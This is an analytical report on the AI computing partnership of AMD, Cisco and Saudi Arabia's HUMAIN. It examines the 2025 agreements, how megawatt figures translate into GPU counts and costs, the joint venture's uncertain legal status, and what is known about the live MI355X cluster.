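# The AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN AI computing project in Saudi Arabia

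## The announcement, the three companies and how AI computing capacity is measured

AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN are building AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia. AMD and Cisco are American technology companies. HUMAIN is a Saudi AI company that the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched in May 2025. On 31 August 2026 the three announced that a cluster of AMD chips was running in the country and serving HUMAIN's customers. They also described a larger phase, planned to begin in 2027, and a goal for 2030.

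According to the joint release from AMD (2026), the running cluster uses AMD's Instinct MI355X, a chip for AI work, and Cisco equipment connects the chips. For the next phase, the companies plan up to 250 megawatts (MW) of systems with AMD's MI400 Series, the generation after the MI355X. They expect the first of that capacity in the second half of 2027 and aim for up to 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, by 2030.

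The 2027 phase and the 2030 goal belong to a joint venture that the companies announced in a November 2025 release (AMD, 2025). In August 2026, the companies wrote that HUMAIN is delivering the computing, but they did not say that the joint venture runs the cluster already in service. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) could easily lead readers to think it does, because the trade site's headline includes the phrase "through HUMAIN joint venture".

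The announcement came on 31 August, the opening day of LEAP, a large technology conference in Riyadh that ran until 3 September. *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Leads AI Era* (2026), from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), put the launches, investments and partnerships at the conference at more than $15 billion. The National, an Emirati newspaper, called the AMD news the first of many announcements expected that week. Much of the coverage is dated September (Evertiq's is 2 September), so a September article about the cluster going live usually reports the 31 August announcement, not a later event.

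### Who does what

AMD supplies the Instinct GPUs that do the AI calculations, the general-purpose EPYC CPUs that run each server, and ROCm, the open software through which programmers use the GPUs. Cisco supplies the network. Its N9000 switches, built on its own Silicon One chips, pass data between the GPUs over optical links that carry 800 gigabits per second. HUMAIN builds and operates the installation and sells the computing. Most of the public information about the project comes from these three companies, which all have a commercial interest in it.

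HUMAIN is the least familiar of the three companies. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs both HUMAIN and PIF, announced it on 12 May 2025, as PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) records. The timing was diplomatic as well as commercial. Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Launches New AI Firm Ahead of Trump’s Visit* (2025) noted that AI was due to feature prominently during the US president's visit to the kingdom. PIF asked HUMAIN to streamline existing data centre initiatives, and by October 2025, according to PIF (2025), the fund had also transferred to it an older AI company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence. PIF remains the majority shareholder, as Semafor's *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (2026) reported.

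HUMAIN has four lines of business: data centres; computing infrastructure and cloud platforms; AI models, including ALLAM, a large language model for Arabic; and finished AI products for particular industries. The project with AMD and Cisco belongs to the first two. HUMAIN's other lines could also use the machines, though the companies present the cluster as a service for customers.

### What a GPU cluster does and what HUMAIN sells

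A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but AI models use much the same kind of arithmetic in enormous quantities. One GPU is too small for the largest models, so operators build GPU clusters. They mount several GPUs in a server, fill rows of racks with servers, and connect them with a network fast enough for hundreds or thousands of GPUs to work on one job.

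Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting them after each step. In a large training run the GPUs must exchange results constantly, so one slow link can delay them all. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests from people or programs. Many requests are independent, and a smaller group of GPUs can often handle each one.

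Training and inference also draw power differently. In *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs*, the Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, observed that training clusters often run near peak power for long periods, while the use of inference machines varies more, as in ordinary computing. The companies advertise the Saudi cluster for both. Middle East AI News reported from the conference that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States.

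HUMAIN sells this capacity as "GPU-as-a-service", renting out GPU time over a network. The operator pays for the machines, the building and the electricity, and bears the risk that expensive chips sit idle if too few customers rent them. A cluster can be live and serving customers while much of it is unrented, and the companies did not say how much of this one is in use.

The announcement uses the phrase "sovereign AI" throughout. The National describes AI sovereignty as a country's ability to run its own digital systems and depend less on foreign states. The companies define it more narrowly. They promise customers locally operated machines and more control over where their data is stored, how they customise models, and how they deploy and govern AI systems.

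HUMAIN could let a Saudi ministry keep its records in the country. It is harder to see how the project reduces reliance on other nations, since American companies supply its processors and switches, and the chips need export authorization from the US government. HUMAIN also sells to customers outside the kingdom, who place their computing under a foreign jurisdiction when they rent in Saudi Arabia. That may suit them, but it is not sovereignty in The National's sense.

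### Why the companies count in megawatts

Companies more often announce the size of an AI cluster as a quantity of electrical power than as a number of chips, partly because power is what limits them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls power a key constraint and calculates that a 1 GW site draws as much electricity as around a million US homes. Power also restricts the choice of location. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives this as a reason that American developers favour states such as Texas, which has abundant natural gas. Developers have to secure electricity and cooling years ahead, often before choosing the exact chips, so megawatts are the one measure available at the planning stage.

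The trouble is that the word covers several different quantities. Epoch AI separates them as layers, each of which contains the one before:

- The GPUs alone.
- The servers. Besides GPUs these hold CPUs, storage and internal connections, and they draw about 1.53 times as much as the GPUs.
- All the computing equipment, or "IT power". Switches between servers and management machines add a further factor of 1.14.
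- The whole facility. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add a factor of about 1.4.

Multiplied together, the factors come to 2.44, so the whole site needs 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches a GPU. These are estimates for a data centre at peak operation, and they rest largely on the specifications of one Nvidia system, the GB200, so AMD's machines may differ somewhat. For the last factor, which also varies between data centres, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

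A hypothetical example shows how much the figures can differ. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs, each drawing 1,000 watts, with Epoch AI's factors rounded to 1.5 for the server and 1.6 for everything beyond it.

| What the figure counts | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 10,000 × 1,000 W | 10 MW |
| Whole servers | 10 MW × 1.5 | 15 MW |
| Building, with its network and cooling | 15 MW × 1.6 | 24 MW |

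The operator could truthfully call this a 10 MW, 15 MW or 24 MW cluster. Someone who hears only "24 MW" would infer 24,000 GPUs if they assume the figure covers only the chips, 16,000 if they assume it covers the servers, and 10,000 if they assume it covers the whole building.

Even when the right layer is known, the number of chips depends on the GPU model. An MI355X can draw up to 1,400 watts, according to Middle East AI News. With those chips, the same 24 MW building would hold only about 7,100. In Epoch AI's formula, the number of chips equals the IT power divided by the product of the power per chip, the server factor and the network factor. An outsider who knows the megawatts still needs the other three figures. A chip count also does not give the amount of computing, since newer chips usually do more calculations per watt.

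AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN did not specify in the August release which layer of power use they meant by 250 MW or 1 GW "of AI infrastructure". Using Epoch AI's conversion factors, 250 MW for a whole facility would leave roughly 100 MW for the GPUs, while 250 MW of IT power would leave about 143 MW. The difference also affects the estimated cost of the 2030 goal. Epoch AI's cost model puts a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, including chips and building, and a gigawatt of total facility power at typically $30 billion.

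Figures for HUMAIN's projects are also easy to mix up because the company has repeatedly used the same round numbers. Separately from the venture with AMD and Cisco, Arab News' *From launch to IPO* lists a 250 MW project with the cloud company Together AI, another 250 MW with Al-Moammar Information Systems that may later grow to 1 GW, and a venture with the Saudi firm Center3 that starts at 250 MW and could also reach 1 GW.

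### How to read "up to", "plan to" and "on track"

The companies qualify their figures for 2027 and 2030. "Up to 250 MW" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a deployment of 50 MW would still fit the wording. "Plan to" expresses an intention. The companies mention no signed order for the new systems in the release. They expect capacity to start coming online in the second half of 2027 but give no date by which all 250 MW should be running.

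"On track" sounds firmer because it suggests that someone has checked progress against a schedule. But the companies published no intermediate targets for the years to 2030, so outsiders cannot check this. If the full 250 MW is delivered, about three quarters of the 1 GW would still remain. Reports of the plan tend to drop the qualifiers. Middle East AI News opened its report with a venture "on track to reach 1 gigawatt" and included "up to" only further down.

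American securities law explains some of this phrasing. The U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5* counts any statement of management's plans and objectives for future operations as forward-looking. In private lawsuits, a company that reports to the US securities regulator is generally not liable for such a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and names important factors that could make the outcome differ. Even without that warning, the plaintiff must prove that the company's executives knew the statement was false or misleading.

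Courts have applied the rule to the words in question. Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Projected Timelines Concerning a New Product Are Forward-Looking Statements* (2021), a law firm's summary, describes a suit over a carmaker's goal of building 5,000 vehicles a week. The plaintiffs alleged that the company knew it would miss the goal but kept saying it was on track. The court held that the goal was "unquestionably a forward-looking statement", and that so was saying "on track" without concrete facts.

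AMD and Cisco both attached such notices to the August release. AMD's expressly covers the plan for 1 GW by 2030, and its list of risks starts with government action such as export regulations and licensing requirements. Cisco's covers the "anticipated timing, consummation and expected benefits" of the joint venture. The word "consummation" is odd because the companies had announced the venture nine months earlier. It may be left over from the first announcement, or it may mean that the deal had not yet closed. HUMAIN, whose shares do not trade publicly, added no notice.

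Listed companies routinely attach these notices, so their presence is no sign that AMD or Cisco doubts the plan. More importantly, the statute does not require companies to update forward-looking statements, and Cisco wrote that it will not necessarily do so. If the schedule slips, the companies may stop repeating it, so silence after August 2026 would be weak evidence about whether the project is on schedule.

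The claim that the cluster is "now live" and serving customers describes the present, so the protection for forward-looking statements does not cover it. AMD and Cisco would take a legal risk by making it falsely. That is a good reason to give it more weight than the figures for 2027 and 2030, even though it also comes from the companies that sell and run the machines.

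## The agreements of May and November 2025

The project started as an agreement between AMD and HUMAIN. They announced it on 13 May 2025 at a Saudi-US investment forum during President Trump's visit to Riyadh. The crown prince had launched HUMAIN the day before. In November, the week the crown prince met Trump in Washington, the two companies and Cisco announced plans for a joint venture.

### The May agreement

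According to AMD (2025), AMD and HUMAIN would invest up to $10 billion and deploy 500 MW of AI computing over five years, in a network of centres "stretching from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States". They named no sites and did not say how they would split the cost. The deal included purchases of AMD's chips, according to Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*, so AMD would get some of the money back as sales.

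Sources differ on whether the 500 MW was a target, a maximum or a minimum. AMD and HUMAIN's release gives the plain number in its body, but AMD's legal notice at the end has "up to 500 megawatts". Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD*, which draws on an interview with AMD senior vice president Keith Strier, gives "at least 500MW".

The budget looks small for that much capacity. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, 500 MW would cost about $15 billion if the figure means facility power and $19 billion if it means IT power. The companies' maximum budget would cover between half and two thirds of that cost. They may have planned to borrow the rest or bring in other investors, or they may have left out some costs, such as the buildings. The release does not break down the budget.

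HUMAIN was to deliver the whole installation, including the data centres, power systems and international fibre links. AMD was to supply the processors and the ROCm software, along with Pensando DPUs, which take over networking work from a server's main processor, and Ryzen AI chips, which run AI on users' own devices. A GPU cluster does not need Ryzen AI chips, so the list seems closer to a summary of AMD's product range than to an order. Cisco does not appear in this release, although Middle East AI News already described it as a partner.

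AMD and HUMAIN also wrote that they were on track to activate "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026. One exaflop is a billion billion (10¹⁸) calculations per second on numbers with a fractional part. The companies did not give the precision of those numbers, and the figure is hard to interpret without it. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can do many more calculations per second on shorter numbers.

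AMD and HUMAIN could have kept the exaflop promise with a very small part of the capacity they were discussing in megawatts, because a few exaflops is a modest amount at AI precision. If one GPU does 5 million billion low-precision calculations per second, roughly the level of the leading AI chips of 2025, then 200 GPUs make an exaflop. If each draws 1,400 watts, as an MI355X can, and Epoch AI's factor of 2.44 covers the rest of the site, those 200 GPUs need about 0.7 MW, and three exaflops would need about 2 MW. On the same assumptions, a 50 MW site would hold some 14,600 GPUs and reach about 73 exaflops.

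### Fifty megawatts a quarter

The release gave no dates between early 2026 and the end of the five years. In May, Middle East AI News reported a nearer target of 50 MW by the fourth quarter of 2025. The plan gained a quarterly schedule in June, when HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, appeared with AMD's Lisa Su at an AMD developer event. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025), the first 50 MW would come online by the end of the year, with another 50 MW module following every quarter.

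At 50 MW a quarter, the partners would have had 150 MW by the middle of 2026 and 500 MW in the first quarter of 2028, about two years ahead of the May agreement's schedule. By the end of 2030 they would have had 1,050 MW, close to the 1 GW they announced in November. The site also listed targets of 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034 for the venture, but these are HUMAIN's targets for the whole company, and the venture could not reach them at that pace.

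Amin and Su promised a total cost of ownership (the price of the equipment plus the cost of running it over its life) 30% below that of any global competitor. The article gives no baseline or calculation for the 30%, only general advantages such as plentiful land and energy. Those advantages help with the cost of buildings and electricity, but any discount on the chips would have to come from AMD.

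In June, according to Middle East AI News, Amin said that work had started on two large campuses, with 11 data centres of 200 MW each, but in November he told Reuters that construction had not yet begun on the various projects. He may have meant different sites, since the campuses' combined 2.2 GW is far more than the AMD agreement needed and could also serve HUMAIN's other partners. Alternatively, the June account may have overstated progress. Middle East AI News labels both its articles as written and edited with the help of AI, which is another reason to treat their details with some care.

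The first 50 MW was due by the end of December, but in mid-November the companies described a different first phase with a later start.

### The joint venture announced in November

On 19 November 2025, according to AMD (2025), AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced "plans to establish a joint venture" with all three as founding investors. They expected it to begin operating in 2026. The first phase would be 100 MW in Saudi Arabia with AMD's MI450 chips, though they later changed this plan. The venture would deploy up to 1 GW by 2030. The companies also shared an ambition to reach "multiple gigawatts", but gave no date.

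Most of what is known about the ownership comes from an interview the chief executives gave Reuters the day before the release. AMD and Cisco would be minority shareholders and share in the venture's profits and losses. Su said HUMAIN would take the lead. The executives disclosed no other financial details, and the venture did not yet have a name.

AMD and Cisco would also be the venture's "exclusive technology partners". The companies have not published the contract, but the phrase ordinarily means that the venture buys its processors from AMD and its network from Cisco. It covers only the venture, so HUMAIN can still buy from other suppliers for its other projects. By May, HUMAIN had already made deals with Nvidia and the chip company Groq.

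The November release does not mention the $10 billion or the sites in the United States that were part of the May agreement. The companies wrote that the venture "advances" their earlier partnership, but they did not say whether the 500 MW counts towards the 1 GW. The November plan seems to have absorbed the May one, so a combined total of 1.5 GW would be a guess, and probably wrong.

Amin told Reuters that the first stage would run entirely on renewable energy. The June account had mentioned a mix of renewable and traditional sources, and the release promises only "efficient power". Amin's promise is demanding because a data centre needs electricity through the night. An operator can meet it hour by hour with batteries or other storage, or it can buy enough renewable electricity over a year to match its total use while drawing on gas-fired power after dark. Reuters did not report which of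 these Amin meant.

HUMAIN already had a buyer for all of the first 100 MW, the video-generation startup Luma AI. Cisco would use its sales force to help sell the remaining capacity, in data centres that were still unbuilt. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, pointed to the company's 25 years of designing incentives for sales teams. Amin described a market of some 4.5 billion people across Asia, Europe, India, the Middle East and Africa, though that figure counts all inhabitants, and very few of them will ever rent a GPU.

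The companies cited a Cisco survey as evidence of Saudi demand. In the survey, 91% of Saudi organisations planned to deploy AI agents, but only 29% had robust GPU capacity. Cisco sells the equipment that would fill this gap. Organisations without GPUs can also rent them from any cloud company, so the survey does not show how much of the demand would go to HUMAIN.

### When a supplier owns part of its customer

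Through the joint venture, AMD and Cisco are buyers as well as sellers of the equipment. In an ordinary sale, AMD would deliver the chips, collect the money and leave HUMAIN to find tenants.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier pays $100 million for 10% of a new company, which then buys $600 million of chips from it. The supplier records $600 million in sales, although $100 million of that may be its own money. If the company finds enough tenants for the machines, the supplier also receives a tenth of the profits and probably gets the next order. If not, the supplier can lose its $100 million and the next order, but it has still taken in $500 million more than it invested. The other owners hold 90% of a company whose idle chips lose value every year.

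As the lead shareholder, HUMAIN would carry most of the loss from an empty data centre. The joint venture lets it commit less of its own capital and gives its suppliers a reason to fix faults quickly and help find customers. But HUMAIN gives up bargaining power, because a buyer tied to one chip supplier cannot threaten to switch to Nvidia when the next generation is priced, unless the contract protects it in some other way. AMD profits from both the chip sales and the venture, so it may prefer a high chip price even where that hurts the venture's results.

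The main attraction for AMD is a committed customer for several generations of chips in a market that Nvidia dominates. AMD has also tried to tie customers to its products by offering them shares. According to AMD (2026), it gave OpenAI and Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares each, about a tenth of the shares then outstanding, at one cent apiece. The rights take effect in stages as those companies buy GPUs and AMD's share price reaches set levels. These deals can make the customer a part-owner of the supplier, the reverse of the Saudi arrangement. OpenAI and Meta each intend to deploy up to 6 GW, so the venture would be a much smaller customer at 1 GW.

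AMD has also guaranteed data centre leases for some unnamed commercial partners. As of June 2026, it could have owed up to $4.1 billion if those partners defaulted. Nothing in the filing connects these guarantees to HUMAIN, but they show how a chip company can take on the risks of a landlord or lender to sell more chips.

Cisco has a different motive. In Cisco's *Q2FY26 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Robbins presented the joint venture as a way to win more business from specialist AI clouds, governments and ordinary businesses. He reported that these customers together placed $350 million of AI orders in one quarter, compared with $2.1 billion from hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest clouds. But in selling computing capacity, Cisco's salespeople would be competing with cloud companies that buy its switches.

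### Whether the venture legally exists

In February 2026, AMD and Cisco still described the venture as a plan. AMD wrote in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it, Cisco and HUMAIN had "announced plans to form a joint venture". Cisco's Robbins used nearly the same words on 11 February and added that the venture expected to begin operations in 2026.

AMD's quarterly filings with the US securities regulator are a better test. A company that has significant influence over a business but does not control it normally uses the equity method, which means it records its stake as an asset, then adds its share of the profits and subtracts its share of the losses. A minority stake in the Saudi venture would probably appear in those filings. AMD already uses the equity method for some 15% stakes.

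At the end of March 2026, AMD (2026) listed only two joint ventures under this heading, neither of them Saudi. Both were with affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese company that packages and tests chips. AMD valued its stakes in them at $182 million, up $6 million since December, which matches its share of their income.

In AMD's next filing, the total had risen by $120 million to $302 million as of 27 June. AMD had also changed the heading from "Equity Joint Ventures" to "Equity Method Investments" and stopped naming the companies. Profits cannot explain the increase, because AMD described its income from these investments as immaterial. AMD probably made a new investment that spring. This may have been the Saudi venture, but AMD has many investments, and it does not mention HUMAIN in the notes to the accounts or in management's overview of the quarter.

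AMD also stated that it had no obligation to fund any of these companies. If the Saudi venture is among them, "sharing losses" would normally mean that AMD can lose only what it has paid in. The absence of the venture's name proves little either way, because AMD had revenue of $11.5 billion that quarter and an investment of this size is too small to need its own line.

The paragraph containing the word "consummation" in Cisco's legal notice of August 2026 is identical to one Cisco used in November 2025, when the venture was only a plan. Cisco evidently reused the text, so the word is not evidence that the venture had yet to be formed by August 2026.

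In November, AMD's notice listed "the expected timing and formation of the joint venture" among the uncertain matters. By August, AMD had dropped the mention of formation and referred to the expected benefits of "AMD's joint venture with Cisco and HUMAIN". This suggests that AMD regarded the venture as established by then, though a lawyer could have made the same change just to shorten the paragraph.

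None of these filings and statements confirms that the venture exists as a legal entity, though it may well exist. They also do not give its name, the size of each stake or how much each company has paid in.

### The promises of 2025

The table lists what the companies promised in 2025, with the speaker or source for each promise. The last column gives the original dates.

| Date | Source | Promise | Due |
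|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | AMD and HUMAIN | Up to $10 billion of investment and 500 MW, from Saudi Arabia to the United States | Within five years |
| 13 May | AMD and HUMAIN | "Multi-exaflop" capacity | Early 2026 |
| May | Middle East AI News, after an interview with AMD's Strier | A first 50 MW | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| June | Amin and Su, reported by Middle East AI News | A further 50 MW module every quarter | From the start of 2026 |
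| June | Amin and Su, reported by Middle East AI News | Total cost of ownership 30% below any global competitor's | No date |
| 18 November | Amin, to Reuters | Construction of the first 100 MW, wholly on renewable power | 2026 |
| 19 November | AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN | Joint venture begins operations | 2026 |
| 19 November | AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN | First phase of 100 MW with MI450 chips | No completion date |
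| 19 November | AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN | Up to 1 GW | 2030 |

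## The live MI355X cluster: its size, its uses and what is undisclosed

The cluster that AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced in August 2026 differs from their 2025 plans. It uses a different chip from the one they chose for the joint venture's first phase, and they announced it eight months after HUMAIN's first 50 MW was due.

The companies call the cluster a "production" deployment, a term for a system that does real work for its users, as opposed to a test or a pilot. The term can apply to a system of any size, even one with a single customer running one application. According to AMD, the cluster serves HUMAIN's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", and HUMAIN can rent it out for anything from training to inference. The companies did not report what customers actually run on it, though Lisa Su's description of an "inference cluster" suggests that inference is the main use.

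Middle East AI News reported Su's statement that the cluster is AMD's largest for inference outside the United States. The statement is not in the joint release or in an AMD executive's later blog post about the conference (AMD, 2026). MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online* also includes it, but the wording is so close to the Middle East AI News report that the article is probably not an independent source.

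Su is in a good position to know where AMD's largest shipments go, so her statement is plausible. But it compares the cluster only with others that use AMD chips, and it doesn't rule out larger AMD machines abroad that do training or scientific work. Su gave no number in either report, and she may have been describing the cluster's planned size rather than its size that day.

### The figure of 13,000 GPUs

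The only published GPU count comes from HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, who said that 13,000 AMD GPUs "will be deployed this year", as Middle East AI News put it. That figure covers all of 2026, and he gave it with four months of the year left, so the number running on 31 August could have been far smaller.

It is also unclear whether Amin's 13,000 GPUs include those already running or are additional. He said "AMD GPUs" without specifying the MI355X, and he did not say that all of them would go into this cluster. HUMAIN launched a smaller product with AMD GPUs on the same day, and his count may include those chips.

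If all 13,000 GPUs are MI355X chips in one cluster, HUMAIN would need 1,625 servers, since these GPUs come eight to a server. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, which makes about 2.3 terabytes per server and 3.7 petabytes (3.7 million gigabytes) in all. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would fit in a single server with more than half the memory to spare. A cluster of this size could therefore run many copies of a large model at once.

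At their maximum of 1,400 watts each, the 13,000 chips would draw 18.2 MW. The companies have not published the power needs of the servers, network and cooling, so the rest of the calculation depends on assumptions. The higher estimate in the table uses Epoch AI's factors, which are based largely on Nvidia's GB200 system.

| What the figure includes | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
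| GPUs alone | 18.2 MW | 18.2 MW |
| Whole servers | × 1.3 = 23.7 MW | × 1.53 = 27.8 MW |
| All computing equipment | × 1.1 = 26.0 MW | × 1.14 = 31.7 MW |
| Whole facility, with cooling and losses | × 1.2 = 31.2 MW | × 1.4 = 44.4 MW |

The lower server factor is a guess based on the number of CPUs. An AMD server of this type normally has one CPU for every four GPUs, while the GB200 has one for every two, so the other parts of an AMD server probably add less. The lower estimate also assumes cooling as efficient as that of the largest cloud companies, which is harder to achieve in Saudi summers, though liquid cooling helps.

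The whole facility would therefore need an estimated power supply of 31 to 44 MW with every chip at full load, though it would usually consume less. This estimate assumes that all the GPUs are installed, and HUMAIN may not have finished the cluster. With half the GPUs installed, the range would be 16 to 22 MW.

### Comparison with the 50 MW due in 2025

With all 13,000 GPUs in place at the end of 2026, HUMAIN would still be short of the first 50 MW, which was due a year earlier. It would have about 60% to 90% of that amount if the 50 MW meant power for the whole facility, or between a half and two thirds if it meant power for computing equipment alone.

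The gap is much wider against the full schedule of June 2025, which called for a total of 250 MW by the end of 2026. Unless HUMAIN has brought a lot of AMD capacity online without announcing it, the project is well behind that schedule.

These numbers do not show why. HUMAIN needed US permission to import the chips, which alone could have delayed the installation. Its buildings may have been late, or the partners may have decided to wait for the newer generation of GPUs. HUMAIN may also have prepared 50 MW of power and cooling on time but filled only part of the space. A shortage of customers could also explain this, but the companies say demand is strong, and no published usage figures for the cluster confirm or contradict them.

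AMD could have met its promise of "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026 with far fewer than 13,000 GPUs. At roughly 200 GPUs to an exaflop, 13,000 would provide about 65 exaflops.

The finished cluster would be substantial by Saudi standards. Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 marks progress for Saudi Arabia’s AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that HUMAIN and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plan to offer up to 50 MW in the country's first "AI Zone" by 2028. The AMD cluster could approach that size about two years earlier. It would still be only 3% to 4% of the joint venture's 1 GW target, assuming that the target also refers to whole facilities.

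### Who owns the cluster

HUMAIN, rather than the joint venture, probably owns the live cluster. In the August release, the companies wrote that HUMAIN "is now delivering" the computing and that the customers are HUMAIN's. Amin called the launch proof of his company's ability to "build, operate and deliver" such systems. The companies mentioned the joint venture only when discussing the 250 MW planned from 2027.

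According to AMD (2025), the venture's first phase was to be 100 MW of MI450 chips. The live cluster uses the older MI355X and, by the estimate above, is less than half that size. This also suggests that it came from the agreement AMD and HUMAIN made in May 2025, before Cisco joined as an investor, rather than from the venture.

There is some evidence that the joint venture owns the live cluster. The companies described the 2027 deployment as "this next phase" of the venture, which implies an earlier one. Evertiq credited the venture with the live system in its headline. Pulse 2.0's *AMD, Cisco, And HUMAIN Bring MI355X AI Systems Live In Saudi Arabia* called the launch the first operational phase of a buildout that could reach 1 GW, which would make the cluster part of the venture. But both articles closely follow the companies' announcement, and neither cites a contract or a separate source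 on ownership. The companies did not state in the release who owns the machines, and HUMAIN could be leasing them.

If HUMAIN bought the cluster, AMD and Cisco made ordinary sales and do not share the loss if the machines go unused. The joint venture would also have no announced capacity in service, and all of its 1 GW would still be to come. The live cluster would then not be evidence that the venture had begun operating in 2026, as the partners expected.

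### What the companies have not disclosed

The August release and the coverage of it leave out most of what a customer or investor would want to know:

- The site. The companies say only that the cluster is in Saudi Arabia. With an address, outsiders could estimate its power from satellite images of the cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does for other data centres.
- The number of GPUs running at launch and the power they draw.
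- The names and number of the customers, and how many are outside the kingdom.
- The price of an hour of GPU time. Without prices, customers cannot tell whether any of the 30% cost advantage that Amin and Su promised in 2025 reaches them.
- The share of the machines in use, and how much of that use is paid.
- The cost of the cluster and who paid for it.

Cloud companies often keep customers' names and contract prices private, so some of this silence is normal. HUMAIN identified no user of the AMD cluster, which is more noticeable because it named a customer for another system that week. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported that the software company Adobe would run AI work in Saudi Arabia on chips from Qualcomm, an American competitor of AMD. HUMAIN also launched a cloud service on Nvidia chips and said that government and business users were already on it.

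HUMAIN described Adobe as the first global software company to move AI workloads onto its computing infrastructure. If that covers all of HUMAIN's machines, the AMD cluster had no global software companies as customers at launch. Its customers could still include AI startups, Saudi businesses, public bodies or companies HUMAIN has invested in. Luma AI, which agreed in 2025 to take the joint venture's first 100 MW, is an obvious candidate, but the companies have not linked it to this cluster.

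Together AI could bring in more users through its partnership with HUMAIN, also announced at the conference. The partnership is meant to connect Saudi computing capacity with customers around the world, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure*. It covers HUMAIN's several types of chip, but Fierce Network does not say that Together AI will sell time on the MI355X machines.

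The launch is good evidence that HUMAIN can install and run a modern GPU cluster, but evidence of demand would have to come from signed contracts, rental income or the share of machines in use. Middle East AI News therefore goes too far in treating the launch as a strong sign that businesses in the region want sovereign AI computing. Fast Company Middle East concluded more cautiously that the first systems are in service, the larger figures are targets, and it is not yet clear whether capacity will grow beyond the initial deployment.

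News searches up to early December 2026 found no later GPU count or other update on the cluster. AMD's blog post about the conference repeats that the cluster is live but omits the 13,000 figure. AMD reported its third-quarter results on 3 November. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), a report for the trade site CRN, says that Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as the first users of AMD's newest systems. HUMAIN was not among them, which is unsurprising because its cluster uses the previous generation.

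HUMAIN's next large computing announcement was an expanded deal with Nvidia, AMD's main competitor. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), dated 22 October, reported new capacity that includes 50 MW for an unnamed US customer, which is more than the top estimate for the entire AMD cluster.

### AI in a Box

AMD and HUMAIN also launched a smaller product on 31 August, called "AI in a Box". It is a ready-made system for Saudi companies that are just starting to use AI, including oil and gas companies, banks and manufacturers. According to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026), it combines AMD's Instinct GPUs and EPYC CPUs with HUMAIN's AI products and services. A company could use it to try out a particular task, or to give more employees access to AI tools, before committing to anything larger.

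The partners present the product as a way to avoid investing in "hyperscale infrastructure", meaning data centres on the scale of the largest cloud companies. A company can already do that by renting a few GPUs from HUMAIN's cluster or another cloud, so the product must have some other advantage, perhaps software that needs little setup. If the machine is installed in the customer's own building, it would also suit a bank or an oil company that does not want its data to leave the premises.

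The name suggests such a machine, but the announcement does not make clear where the hardware will go. AMD also calls the product the "HUMAIN AI Application Platform", which sounds more like software that HUMAIN could host itself. The companies did not disclose the price, the GPU model, the number of GPUs per system or any buyer.

The box could help HUMAIN find future tenants for its large clusters, since a company that succeeds with a small system may later need more computing than that system can provide. The boxes themselves would add little capacity. If each held eight GPUs, a hundred boxes would contain 800, about 6% of Amin's figure for the year.

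## How the MI355X chips, AMD's software and Cisco's network work together

Suppose an employee of a Saudi bank asks a language model on HUMAIN's cluster to summarise a long contract. The bank's program sends the text to the data centre, where a routing program picks a server with room for the request. HUMAIN has not described its serving software, so the steps below are the usual ones for running a large model on AMD machines.

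The server's EPYC CPU splits the text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model works with. Serving software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, groups the request with other customers' requests and passes the batch to the GPUs through ROCm.

The GPUs then work in two phases, as Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2*, a benchmark report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the first, called prefill, they process all the contract's tokens in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They keep the intermediate results in a part of memory called the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. In the second, called decode, they write the summary one token at a time. For each token, they must read the model's parameters and the request's cache from memory, but they do few calculations with each number they read.

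Processing a long contract can delay other users' answers if the same GPUs handle both prefill and decode. Large operators therefore often run the two phases on separate groups of GPUs, which requires sending the cache from one group to the other. In HUMAIN's cluster, the cache would cross Cisco's switches.

### The chip and its memory

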